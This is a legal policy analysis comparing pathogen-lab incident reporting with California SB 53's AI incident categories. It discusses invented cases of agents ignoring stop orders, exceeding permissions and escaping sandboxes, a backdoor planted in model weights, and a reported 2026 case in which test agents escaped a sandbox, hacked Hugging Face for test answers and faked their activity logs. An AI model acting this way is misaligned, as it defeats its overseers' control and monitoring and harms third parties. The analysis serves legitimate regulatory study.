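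The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incident response* requires laboratories to plan for "inventory discrepancies" as well as for theft, loss and release, which implies that a discrepancy is not always a loss. If a vial is missing but a notebook shows within minutes that a scientist used it up on Tuesday, the laboratory has accounted for it and probably needs only to correct the record and explain the mismatch. An extra vial that appears in no record would also be a discrepancy, but not a loss.

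The rules do not specify how long staff may search before an unexplained discrepancy becomes a loss. Laboratories are expected to report even when they are unsure whether anything reportable has happened, according to *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). The CDC then decides whether there was a theft, loss or release, and closes the file if there was not.

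The recipient of a select agent shipment must notify the CDC or APHIS immediately if the package has not arrived within 48 hours after its expected delivery time, or if it is so damaged that its contents may have escaped. Transport ends only when a person with federal approval to handle select agents receives the package, so delivery to an unapproved mail room clerk does not end it.

The waiting period spares officials from being notified of every late delivery, but it also means they may not learn until Wednesday that a package was stolen on Monday afternoon, unless someone discovers the theft sooner. The rule works only if recipients keep track of when a shipment is overdue, but HHS OIG's *The Food and Drug Administration Generally Complied With Federal Requirements* found that the security plans of eight of the agency's 11 registered entities lacked certain procedures for giving this notice.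 Shipping problems were common in the program's early years. In HHS and USDA's *Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents or Toxins*, which covers February 2003 to the end of 2006, 12 of the 28 possible losses involved incomplete shipments and ten involved inventory discrepancies.

### SB 53's category for model weights

The first category of critical safety incident in California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) is unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury".

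Without the words about injury, which were added late to the bill, the category would be broad. It would include an intruder opening the file without copying it, since that is unauthorized access. It would also include changing one number among billions, since the law defines a model weight as a single "numerical parameter" adjusted in training, and changing one would be a modification.

If nobody had been hurt, a developer's lawyer would not need to dispute any of this. The injury requirement is also hard to read as applying only to exfiltration, the last act in the list. All three acts share one object, the model weights, and the requirement comes after that object, so it naturally applies to all of them.

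It is less clear how direct the connection to the injury must be. Suppose a thief uses a stolen model to write malicious software, the software shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies while an ambulance is taking her to another hospital. The theft contributed to her death only through later events and another person's choices. The EU definition would cover harm that a system causes "indirectly". California's weights category does not include that word, so a developer could argue that the death resulted from the attack rather than the theft.

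SB 53 also has no counterpart to the reportable loss of a select agent. If a developer ships a drive containing model weights to another data centre and it never arrives, the developer has failed to account for a copy of its model and may not know whether anyone has opened the drive. That uncertainty would be a reason to report under the pathogen rules, but the missing drive is not an incident under SB 53 unless someone gains access to the weights and an injury follows.

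Someone can also copy much of a model's ability without accessing its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. A competitor who secretly collected millions of answers might produce a fairly close imitation, but the weights category would not apply even if the imitation later helped to injure someone.

### Why the injury may never come to light

A harm condition works tolerably well when the organisation that must report is likely to see the harm. With stolen weights it usually is not, for reasons that build on one another:

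1. A thief who takes a vial leaves a gap in the freezer. A thief who copies weights leaves the original file exactly as it was.
2. Counting the files therefore reveals nothing. The developer has to rely on other evidence, such as an access log, an unusually large transfer of data or a tip from an employee.
3. The thief can run the copy on his own computers, where the developer sees neither his requests nor the model's answers.
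4. If he uses the model to hurt someone, the victim and the police may have no reason to connect the injury with that model or its developer.
5. Under SB 53, a developer must report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. In this category there is no such incident without an injury, and a developer that never learns of the injury never discovers one.

A developer can therefore know about a theft for years without having to report it to California, even if the thief has in fact been using the model to injure people.

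Stealing a pathogen is more likely than copying model weights to leave something missing, but the difference is smaller than it looks because a laboratory worker can grow a second culture and leave the first in place. Whether a developer detects the copying depends on how well it monitors its own systems. A frontier model is a very large file, and a careful company may well notice someone moving it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, but it does not require anything like a laboratory's record of who took out which vial and when.

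The third step is the strongest. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses its service and search the records of what he asked, but it can do neither when someone runs the model from stolen weights. The fourth is less certain, because the police might seize the thief's computers and find the model on them, or he might boast about what he had done. But the developer would still have to find out, and SB 53 does not make anyone responsible for tracking a stolen model. The law requires large developers to describe how they identify critical safety incidents, but it does not require them to look for people harmed as a result of a theft.

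### An insider, a saboteur and an open model

Suppose an engineer who is authorized to work on a model copies its weights to a drive at home without permission, but never runs them. This is exfiltration, even though he was allowed to access the weights. Because nobody was hurt, the developer never has to report it under SB 53. By contrast, if a scientist took home a vial of plague bacteria and left it in her freezer, her laboratory would have to report a theft as soon as it found out.

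The developer can get the drive back and still not know whether the engineer made a second copy, whereas the laboratory can be fairly confident that the danger is over if it gets the vial back with its seal unbroken. The law that requires a report even after recovery therefore applies to the vial, which is more likely to be recovered completely.

An outsider could also break in and alter the weights so that the model writes insecure software whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. The developer can detect this with something like an inventory check, by computing a short digital fingerprint of the file and comparing it with one recorded earlier. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. If the developer's engineers notice the mismatch and restore the original file before anyone is hurt, the event is a near miss, and the developer does not have to report it to California.

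The result is the same if the sabotage succeeds but causes only financial loss. For example, criminals might use the insecure software to steal $300 million from a bank's customers. Property damage does not count in the weights category, and the amount is too small for the catastrophic-risk category. But if the altered model gave a patient dangerous advice and she was injured, the developer would have to report. It would also be better placed to learn of the injury than after a theft, because it would have been running the altered model itself.

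Under SB 53, a developer can deploy a model by making it available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Someone who downloads openly published weights, removes the model's safeguards and uses it to hurt a person has not gained unauthorized access to the weights. The weights category therefore does not apply, although the catastrophic-risk category might if the harm were great enough.

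SB 53 does not define "unauthorized", so it is unclear whether the word covers access by a user who ignores licence terms forbidding work on weapons. The more natural reading is that it does not, because he had permission to obtain the weights and misused them afterwards, but the text does not rule out the other reading.

The order of events can also matter. A thief might copy the weights in March, the developer might publish them in June, and the thief might use his copy to injure someone in September. The copying was unauthorized, but by September the thief could have downloaded the same file legally, so the developer could argue that the injury did not result from the theft. The developer could not make that argument about an injury in April, before the weights were published.

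### Whether theft alone should be enough

The best defence of the harm condition is that other laws already deal with theft. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a company's computers and take information, and trade secret law can apply to an insider who was allowed to see what he took. A company can call the FBI, which is better equipped to catch a thief than a state emergency office. If the intruder also took customers' personal data, breach-notification law may require the company to tell the customers. A listed company may have to tell its investors about a theft that significantly affects its business.

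Secrecy matters more for reports of stolen model weights than for most other reports, because the developer may not yet have fixed the vulnerability that the thief used, and publicity could alert the thief to the investigation. A rule covering any unauthorized access would require developers to report trivial events, such as an employee opening the wrong folder, as well as the theft of a complete model.

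A developer could comply with existing criminal, breach-notification and investor-disclosure laws and still tell no public safety agency that its model weights had been stolen. Criminal law applies to the thief and does not generally require the victim to report the theft. Breach-notification laws mainly protect people whose personal information has been taken, and model weights are not ordinarily personal information. A duty to tell investors depends on the theft's effect on the business, which may be small even when the danger to the public is large.

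SB 53 prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it is carrying out its safety framework. A developer that learned its weights had been stolen could not safely announce that they were secure, but it may be able to avoid violating this rule by saying nothing.

SB 53 also addresses part of the concern about secrecy, since incident reports are brief and closed to the public. Before sharing a report, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. However, the law explicitly limits access to staff with a specific need to know only for reports about a developer's internal use of its models, which might not include a theft by an outsider. Legislators could extend that protection to all reports of theft, even if no one has been injured.

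The main reason to report a theft is that a government may still be able to limit the harm. It could arrest the insider before he sells the drive, ask a hosting company to preserve or shut down the server holding the copy, or warn other developers about the method of attack. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the government could also tell hospitals and power companies to prepare. Once someone has been injured, some of these steps are still possible, but the thief has had longer to make and share copies.

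Federal rules for dangerous materials follow this reasoning. The select agent program refers reported losses to the FBI even though most turn out to be innocent. The nuclear rules are stricter. Under a regulation reproduced by FindLaw, a licensee with a gram or more of plutonium or certain kinds of uranium must generally notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one hour of discovering a loss, theft, or attempted theft.

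SB 53 requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But this duty would not apply to a theft that had not yet hurt anyone, even if the developer learned on Monday that a violent group had the stolen model and planned to use it on Friday.

If a foreign intelligence service has copied the weights to its own computers, no American agency is likely to get them back, even with early notice. But a report to California would still let the authorities warn likely targets. A developer that follows the EU's voluntary code, which covers such thefts, would have prepared much of the information for the report anyway.

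## Release from containment and loss of control

Under the select agent rules, a pathogen's escape from a laboratory is a release even if no one stole it and no vial is missing. Similarly, a frontier model's behaviour may be a "loss of control" under SB 53 if the model acts beyond its developer's limits, even if its weights stay where they should be.

### The two kinds of release

Under the regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, a laboratory must notify the CDC or APHIS immediately if it discovers a release that causes "occupational exposure" or a release "outside of the primary barriers of the biocontainment area". The laboratory must also tell the police about a theft or loss, but not about a release.

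A primary barrier is the equipment closest to the agent, such as a biosafety cabinet. This is an enclosed workbench with a fan that draws air inward and a filter that cleans it on the way out. The laboratory's walls, doors and ventilation form the secondary barrier. Bacteria on the laboratory floor are therefore outside their primary barrier, even if they are still behind a locked door. But cattle are too large for a cabinet, so in laboratories for infected livestock the room itself serves as the primary barrier.

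The regulation defines occupational exposure as "reasonably anticipated" contact with an agent that may result from an employee's duties, whether through the skin, eyes, mucous membranes or a wound, or by breathing it in. The wording is odd for an accident because it describes contact that could be expected from a job rather than contact that took place. However, it helps laboratories because they don't have to prove that the agent entered a worker's body before they report. The rule for plant pathogens, in FindLaw's copy, covers only escape beyond the primary barriers, presumably because those organisms rarely make people ill.

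The regulation does not define "release", and the Federal Select Agent Program's website only repeats the two parts of the reporting duty. Guidance from June 2010 gave a more practical test. It said laboratories should report as a release any incident that triggers medical surveillance or preventive treatment after a possible exposure. A laboratory knows whether a doctor prescribed a worker antibiotics or told her to watch for a fever, even if it cannot tell whether she inhaled anything.

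The weakness of this test is that reporting depends on a medical decision. A cautious doctor will generate more reports than a relaxed one from the same accidents, and a laboratory that wanted to avoid a report would have a reason not to send the worker to a doctor.

The current instructions for the Federal Select Agent Program's reporting form, *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft*, only direct laboratories to record the surveillance they provided and do not repeat the 2010 test. But the program's *Incident Response Plan* guidance lists both medical surveillance and notifying the program as steps to take after a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal, so those injuries still call for both.

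Events that are not releases can also need medical follow-up. For Tier 1 agents, the highest-risk group, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Occupational Health Program* guidance calls for a risk assessment after breaches of safety practice, laboratory injuries and unexplained fevers. It lists reportable releases separately, which implies that some of the other events need a doctor's attention but not a report.

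In January 2024 the CDC proposed to put a definition of release into the regulation. Under CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), any of five events would count:

- an incident that exposes a worker to an agent or toxin;
- an incident that exposes an animal or plant;
- a failure of containment equipment, if one would reasonably anticipate that some of the agent got out;
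- a failure or breach of protective equipment in the presence of an agent;
- a failure of biosafety procedures, if one would reasonably anticipate that the agent was outside containment.

Under the last three, a laboratory would have to report the failure of a safeguard without showing that anything had passed through it.

The definition has not taken effect. In December 2024 the government finalized only the changes to the list of agents and left the definitions to "a separate final rule" (Federal Register, 2024). As of 18 August 2026, the regulation still did not define release. In September, Learn Laws described the duty to report discovered samples, another part of the 2024 package, as still only proposed.

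### Form 3 for a needlestick

If a technician pricks her finger on a needle from an Ebola-infected animal, her laboratory first telephones or emails the CDC or APHIS with the basic facts, including where the release occurred, how long it lasted, how many people it may have exposed and what hazards it poses. Within seven days the laboratory must send a completed APHIS/CDC Form 3, *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft*. The agencies estimate that the form takes an hour to complete.

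The laboratory names the agent and its strain, gives the room and biosafety level, and marks the incident as a release or potential exposure. It picks "needle stick/sharps" from a list of accident types that also includes spills, animal bites, failures of protective equipment or machinery, failed decontamination, and work on an open bench.

Next the laboratory states whether anything escaped the containment barriers and, if so, whether it got beyond the cabinet, the laboratory, or every barrier the facility has. For the needlestick, the laboratory may well answer that nothing escaped. Exposure has its own entry, so the laboratory can still report that one person was exposed.

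The form also has an entry for infection, where "not currently known" is the correct answer for a technician in her first week of quarantine. The laboratory then lists what she was wearing, what medical care she received, and what it has changed to prevent another accident. It may enter "no treatment" for medical care and "none" for changes. A timeline of events goes in an appendix.

The laboratory must also rate the incident's severity as negligible, low, moderate or high. The instructions give no criteria for these grades. The Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3 Quick Reference Guide* advises choosing the one that "best fits this incident" and adds that the laboratory may consider impact and consequences. One laboratory could rate the needlestick negligible because the technician stayed well, while another could rate it high because Ebola kills roughly half the people it infects.

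The ratings are therefore poor evidence for comparing accidents across laboratories. But including "negligible" as a grade on the form is useful, because a laboratory cannot then justify not filing one by calling an accident negligible.

### A spill and a torn glove

Suppose a researcher drops a flask inside a biosafety cabinet while the fan is running. The liquid stays on the work surface, and her gloves and sleeves are dry. The form lists spills as a type of accident, but this spill is not a release under the regulation because it has not exposed her or passed the primary barrier. It would be a release if a few drops ran over the front edge onto the floor.

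The answer would be less clear if the fan had stopped ten minutes earlier without anyone noticing. Airborne droplets could have drifted into the room, but nobody could show that they did. Under the 2010 test, the laboratory would have to report if its doctor decided to monitor her. Under the definition proposed in 2024, it would probably have to report anyway, because the equipment failure makes it reasonable to expect an escape.

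Suppose a laboratory worker finishes handling infected tissue and finds a tear in her glove. If she wore only one pair, the laboratory can reasonably assume that the tissue touched her skin, and it should report an exposure. If she wore two pairs and the inner glove is intact and dry, she was probably not exposed, and the laboratory could reasonably decide that nothing reportable happened.

The 2024 definition would remove that choice. Unlike its clauses on machinery and procedures, its clause on protective equipment applies to any breach in the presence of an agent, whether or not anyone would expect the agent to have escaped. Read literally, it would require a report for every torn outer glove, even though the second pair is there to make such a tear harmless.

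### The Tulane release

Unlike in these examples, nobody at the Tulane National Primate Research Center in Covington, Louisiana, noticed the accident when it happened or soon afterwards. Researchers there were working with *Burkholderia pseudomallei* in a mouse laboratory to develop a vaccine, according to CBS News' *Investigators find likely cause of bioterror bacteria transmission at lab*. The bacterium is a Tier 1 select agent and causes melioidosis, a sometimes fatal disease found mostly in the tropics.

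The first sign of the release came when two monkeys from the centre's breeding colony, which was separate from the mouse laboratory, developed melioidosis. In mid-January 2015 the CDC determined that their strain was identical to the one in the laboratory, according to its *Conclusion of Select Agent Inquiry into Burkholderia pseudomallei Release* (2015). Fox News' *Louisiana germ release likely due to lax use of lab garments* reported that eight monkeys kept outside the laboratory were eventually found to be infected, and that officials thought the bacteria had escaped in November 2014.

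Investigators never identified the specific event responsible, but the most likely explanation was that workers carried the bacterium out on their clothing. Some workers tied and removed their outer garments carelessly, and they commonly walked to other parts of the centre in the scrubs and shoes they had worn underneath. Staff also frequently entered the laboratory without appropriate protective clothing. One employee tested positive for the bacterium but stayed healthy. All select agent research at the centre stopped on 11 February 2015, and Tulane had to satisfy federal inspectors before it could resume.

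The monkeys had been living in cages with dirt and grass floors. The bacterium grows in warm, moist soil, so officials worried that it might have spread into the surrounding land, according to Healthbeat's *Monkey escape is latest safety breach involving Tulane research facility* (2025). The CDC closed its inquiry without finding evidence that the bacterium had spread there.

This was clearly a release, whoever carried the bacteria, because they got past the primary barriers and infected monkeys in another part of the site. The match between the strains was important evidence because the select agent rules exclude organisms in their natural environment. If the monkeys had caught the infection from wild bacteria, it would not have been a release.

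The monkeys' illness was the first sign of the escape, so the escape came to light no sooner under the containment condition than it would have under a condition based on harm to animals. The laboratory also could not have reliably estimated how much was released or for how long, because investigators could not establish how the release happened.

The 2024 definition might have worked better. Entering the laboratory without protective clothing is arguably a failure of biosafety procedures. If staff had good reason to think that bacteria were leaving on their clothes, the centre would have had to report the practice before any monkey fell ill. But staff who were used to this shortcut would have been unlikely to recognise it as an incident.

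### California's undefined phrase

The third category of critical safety incident in California's SB 53 is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The enacted law's definitions section includes ordinary words such as "deploy" and "property" but not this phrase. It is unclear whose control must fail, how completely, and for how long.

Elsewhere, the law defines catastrophic risk to include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and it requires large developers to manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. Both phrases describe a model that gets around a control. A developer could also lose control of a model through an ordinary malfunction, such as a software fault that disables the command to stop it. The legislature used different words for the third category, which suggests that this category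 includes such failures.

However, the act's findings list loss of control, along with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, as an example of what could make advanced AI catastrophic. This suggests that the term means something more serious than an everyday malfunction.

The act does not assign anyone to settle the question. The Department of Technology's yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York may get an answer first, because its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation.

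### Three definitions of loss of control

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice (2025) includes loss of control among the risks that providers must assess. It describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control much more narrowly, as scenarios in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control".

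*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, grades events by severity and persistence. The lowest grade is "deviation", followed by "bounded" and then "strict" loss of control.

Three invented incidents show how far apart these definitions are. Each involves an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks by using software tools:

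- A hospital's agent is deleting old files when an engineer orders it to stop. It carries on for four minutes, until she cuts off its access.
- A company's agent has permission to read sales records. It finds an administrator's password in one of them and uses it to change figures that it had no permission to change.
- A developer is testing an agent in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers with no internet connection. The agent finds a flaw in the isolation and copies its own weights to a server that the developer cannot identify.

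| Incident | EU code | *International AI Safety Report* | *Loss of Control Playbook* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ignores a stop order | Probably, since the engineer could shut it down but not direct it | No, since she regained control | Probably deviation |
| Agent exceeds its permissions | Doubtful, since it might have obeyed an order to stop | No | Probably deviation |
| Agent leaves its test environment | Yes, since the developer cannot shut down the copy | Perhaps, depending on whether anyone can find the server | Depends on how long the copy runs and what damage it does |

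Under the EU code, whether the engineer lost control of the hospital agent depends on how "or" is read. She lost control when the agent ignored her if losing any one of the three abilities is enough, but not if she had to lose all three. The word "reliably" is also open to interpretation, because an agent might obey 99 stop orders and ignore the hundredth.

The sales agent is the hardest to classify. It broke a rule, but no one tried and failed to stop it. Whether its owner lost control of it or merely failed to supervise it depends partly on how one defines "loss of control".

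None of the three incidents would be reportable under SB 53's third category, because nobody was hurt. But suppose the hospital agent deleted a patient's allergy record during those four minutes, and a nurse then gave the patient penicillin, which made her seriously ill. The developer would probably have to report the incident if the EU code's definition applied, but not if the *International AI Safety Report*'s did.

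The narrower definition does not suit a reporting law, because a developer could seldom be sure within SB 53's 15-day deadline that there was no way to regain control. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the definition to discuss possible futures rather than to classify incidents, so this is not a flaw in the report.

A very broad reading would also cause problems. If a model is out of control whenever it does something its developer did not intend, then the faulty update that killed 60 hospital patients was a loss of control, and so was any similar fault that injured one patient. Developers would have to report almost every harmful malfunction, and the act's much higher threshold for catastrophic risk would have little effect.

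The EU code's definition is probably the most workable of the three for California. Under it, the hospital update would not be a loss of control if the developer could withdraw the update once it learned of the fault. The chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide is harder to classify. Its developer can shut it down, but if the chatbot still behaved this way after the company had repeatedly trained the model not to, one could fairly argue that the company could not reliably direct it.

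### How far the laboratory comparison holds

A containment condition would make an incident reportable even if no one was injured, but an AI law would need an equivalent of the biosafety cabinet. A laboratory's barriers are mostly physical, and the laboratory specifies them before work begins. Each biosafety level on Form 3 implies a known set of equipment and practices. An inspector can tell whether a spill is inside the cabinet without knowing anything about the experiment. The laboratory must also test its accident response plan with a drill at least once a year.

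The limits on a model are often much less definite. Its developer may enforce some in software (by withholding a password, for instance), state others in a sentence of instructions, and leave the rest to common sense. The limits also change with the task. An agent that runs a program on an outside server may be doing its job in one task and breaking out of a test in another. If a user tells an agent to fix a login problem and the agent resets every customer's password, reasonable people could disagree about whether it exceeded its permission or did the job badly.

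Stix and colleagues recommend that developers restrict a model's permissions, its access to tools and resources, and the settings in which they deploy it. A reporting rule could use these restrictions as its boundary, but only if developers write them down in enough detail for someone else to check.

The contrast between laboratory and AI containment is not absolute. Tulane's containment depended on people changing their clothes, and the bacteria probably got out because people did not. Some AI barriers are nearly as definite as a biosafety cabinet. Engineers set up a sandbox before a test starts, and they can check network logs to see whether anything crossed its boundary. The comparison with laboratory containment works best for sandboxes, fairly well for passwords and accounts, and worst for instructions in ordinary language.

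Even with better record-keeping, AI models would still differ from bacteria in that a capable model may search for flaws in its containment. It may also leave its sandbox by a route that its developer opened on purpose, such as a tool for downloading software. A rule that applied only when a barrier broke would miss that kind of escape. It would be safer to define the area in which the model must stay than to list the barriers around it.

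### What a containment condition for AI would have to specify

A simple version might require a report whenever a frontier model gains access to a computer, account or network outside the limits recorded for its task, even if no harm follows. The agent that used the administrator's password and the one that left its sandbox would both qualify. The hospital agent would not, because it deleted only files it had permission to delete.

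The select agent rule has a separate provision for exposure because a needle can infect a worker without anything leaving the containment area. An AI rule would similarly need a separate provision for a model that continues after an authorized person orders it to stop.

Before each task, the developer would have to record the limits on what the model may do. Otherwise it could decide afterwards that whatever the model had done was allowed. SB 53 does not require this record. Even with one, a developer could avoid reports by setting limits so wide that no model would exceed them. This is harder for a laboratory because federal inspectors can examine its barriers. An AI regulator might have to set some minimum limits, such as barring models from the public internet during dangerous-capability tests.

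The rule would also have to distinguish attempts from successes. An agent may be refused access to files many times a day. These refusals are like spills inside a biosafety cabinet, because the barrier held. Reporting each one would swamp the regulator, but a model that tried 10,000 passwords in an hour would be worth knowing about even if none of them worked.

Developers often put one barrier inside another, so a rule would need to specify which barrier's breach must be reported. A model might escape from its sandbox into the developer's internal network and get no further. Form 3 records how many layers of containment a biological agent has passed, and an AI version could have entries for the sandbox, the company's network and the outside world. If researchers deliberately put a weak sandbox inside a strong one to see whether a model would break out, only an escape from the strong one would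 need a report.

Once a model is on sale, customers set many of its permissions, and the developer, who must report incidents, may never see them. A containment condition would therefore have to cover only tests and other activity on the developer's own systems, or else require customers to tell the developer when an agent exceeds its limits.

Sometimes a developer cannot tell whether a model got out, for example because a sandbox failed for an hour and the logs for that hour are gone. One solution, from the CDC's proposed wording, is to require a report if an escape would reasonably be anticipated, even if nobody can prove it happened.

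The 2010 laboratory guidance suggests another trigger for reporting. A regulator could require a report whenever a developer revokes a model's passwords, disconnects machines or halts a run to contain the model. These actions leave records, and relying on them would avoid arguments about what the model's instructions meant. But as with the doctor's decision in the laboratory, a developer that did nothing about an escape would not have to report it.

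## Deceptive evasion of controls and the Hugging Face intrusion

SB 53's fourth category of critical safety incident, a model's deception of its developer, applies even if nobody is hurt. In AGORA's copy of the act, the category has four elements, and a developer need not report an event under it if any one of them is missing:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer.
2. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
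3. This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
4. It happens in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The select agent definitions have no counterpart to deceptive evasion of controls, because a pathogen can survive a disinfectant or escape through a torn filter but cannot mislead the people watching it. A scientist who steals a vial might falsify an inventory to delay discovery, but the reportable event is still the theft.

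### What each element requires

SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques". Deceiving people ordinarily means making them believe something false, usually on purpose. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. A developer can avoid part of this difficulty by looking at what the model did. If it wrote a false log entry that made a forbidden action look permitted, the entry was deceptive whether or not the model can be said to have intentions.

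The words "to subvert" still seem to require some purpose. A model that loses track of a long task and wrongly reports that it made a backup has made a mistake. If a model's false statements appear only where it has broken a rule, they are unlikely to be mistakes. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and that text may show why a model made a false entry.

An agent's silence is harder to classify. If a developer tells an agent to list every file it downloads and the agent leaves one out, the list is misleading, but an agent that was never asked for a list isn't hiding anything by not providing one.

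An agent can also defeat monitoring without deceiving anyone. If it finds an administrator's password and uses it to switch off logging, it has subverted the developer's monitoring, but the developer can see that the logs have stopped. One could argue that logging in as the administrator is itself a false claim about identity, but the act does not settle whether misleading a computer counts as misleading the company that owns it.

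The deception must be aimed at the developer, and the controls must be the developer's own. This excludes much bad behaviour towards customers and outside testers. Arnold and Llerena describe a test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in which a model was asked to update a web app and instead took a screenshot of a fake version. The model deceived METR rather than its developer. If the developer had run the same test to decide whether the model was safe to release, the test would have been one of its controls, and the fake screenshot might have subverted it.

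The third element protects research by excluding evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", which in context means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. Developers sometimes deliberately give a model a chance to misbehave, for example by leaving a log file open to editing and watching whether the model tampers with it. If they had to report every case in which the model did so, they would have a reason to stop testing. The exclusion is limited to such evaluations and does not mention training or a developer's everyday use of its own models.

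Four invented incidents show how the first three elements work together:

| Incident | Deceives the developer? | Subverts its controls or monitoring? | Outside a test for deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes failing software tests and tells a customer that everything passed | No, it deceives the customer | No | Yes |
| An agent working for its developer uses a password it found to switch off logging | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
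| An agent doing routine work for its developer rewrites a log to hide a forbidden download | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent rewrites the log in a test where researchers left it open on purpose | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the agent that hides a download during routine work clearly meets all three, and its developer would still have to consider the fourth element. It would be hard to connect the deception with a catastrophe if the agent had downloaded a set of fonts, but much easier if it had downloaded tools for attacking power networks.

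The fourth element is the most difficult because it depends on the act's definition of catastrophic risk. The deception must demonstrate a material increase in that risk, but the act does not specify the baseline for measuring the increase.

One could compare the danger before and after the event, in which case an agent that its developer has caught and shut down may not have increased it. One could also compare what the developer had reason to believe about the danger before the event with what it has reason to believe now. An agent that hides its tracks may reveal that every copy of the same model is more dangerous than earlier tests suggested, even though this copy is no longer running. The word "demonstrates" fits the second comparison better, since an event can demonstrate a risk that already existed.

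Lawyers could also disagree about whether an increase in risk is large enough to be material. Suppose a developer had put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from its model at 1 in 100,000 and, after an incident, raised the estimate to 1 in 10,000. The increase could be called material because the risk is ten times higher, or immaterial because the risk is still small. Few developers will have estimates this definite.

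A developer has no duty to report if any one of the four elements is missing, so doubts about each one add up. If a developer thought each element 70% likely to be met, and the four were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be about 24%. The true figure would be higher because the elements are not really independent, since evidence that a model carefully hid its actions supports several at once.

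### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken in, built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable, unreleased one.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox with no internet access. The agents escaped, reached the internet, and reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, so they broke into its systems to look for them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

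The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, cites Politico's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. According to KQED, this was days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

John Lindsay, who leads strategic security engagement at OpenAI, told the hearing on 10 August that three unusual conditions had coincided: the agents had improvised a way to pass information between separate test runs, one of the models was highly persistent, and the tests ran with reduced safeguards. He also said OpenAI had found no sign that the agents had taken its own customers' data or gained broad access to Hugging Face customers' data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference the same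 month that the models had worked together through message boards, without humans.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent report in late August. According to a summary by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are the most important finding for SB 53. The state had given its view of the case before the report appeared.

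### Applying the harm-based categories

Arnold and Llerena applied the act's categories to the intrusion in July, when much less was known about it. They quickly set aside the three that require actual harm, because the intrusion had caused no physical injury and only limited financial loss. Those three still do not apply, though each for a different reason.

Hugging Face stores model files, so an intruder there could in principle reach some weights. But even if the agents had opened a frontier model's files, OpenAI would have had to report this under the weights category only if someone had been injured as a result.

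The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the act lists both kinds of conduct under catastrophic risk. But the damage was far below $1 billion. Even if a catastrophic risk can materialize without a loss that large, OpenAI could argue that agents looking for test answers never created a material risk of one.

OpenAI very probably lost control of the agents under the EU code's definition. For days the company did not know that its agents were inside another firm's systems, so it could hardly direct them or shut them down. Whether it had lost control made no legal difference, however, because nobody was hurt.

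Lindsay would not give the hearing a "categorical legal or policy classification" while the investigation was unfinished. He said loss of control has technical and legal meanings, and the company considers several factors, including whether a model was pursuing the objective it had been given and whether humans could contain it. The first factor could favour OpenAI, because the agents were trying to pass the test they had been set. But it would be a poor reason to conclude that the company was in control, since a model can pursue its assigned goal by means that nobody would have permitted.

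### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

In July, Arnold and Llerena found the deception element arguable. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to complete their developer's evaluation with stolen information, which looks deceptive, but they might have been using every available means to solve the problem. It was unclear from the public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

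The faked logs largely settle that question. A developer's staff rely on activity logs to see what an agent has done, so an agent that falsifies its log misleads them and weakens their monitoring. The secret messages are weaker evidence, because agents might share information through an unapproved channel without trying to mislead anyone.

OpenAI could still argue that the agents faked the entries to satisfy whatever was scoring the test, not to escape notice. This would weaken the case under the second element, but it might not defeat it. A developer tests a model's hacking ability partly to learn how dangerous the model is, so the test is itself a form of monitoring. If the agents pass with stolen answers and a false record of how they got them, they mislead the developer about its own model.

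The act requires only "a frontier model" that behaves this way, so it would be enough if one of the 700 agents faked its log to subvert OpenAI's monitoring, even though some left theirs alone.

### The evaluation exclusion in the text and in the press

KQED reported that California's law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Mission Local described the reportable incidents as ones that happen outside an evaluation. Both accounts overstate how broad the exclusion is.

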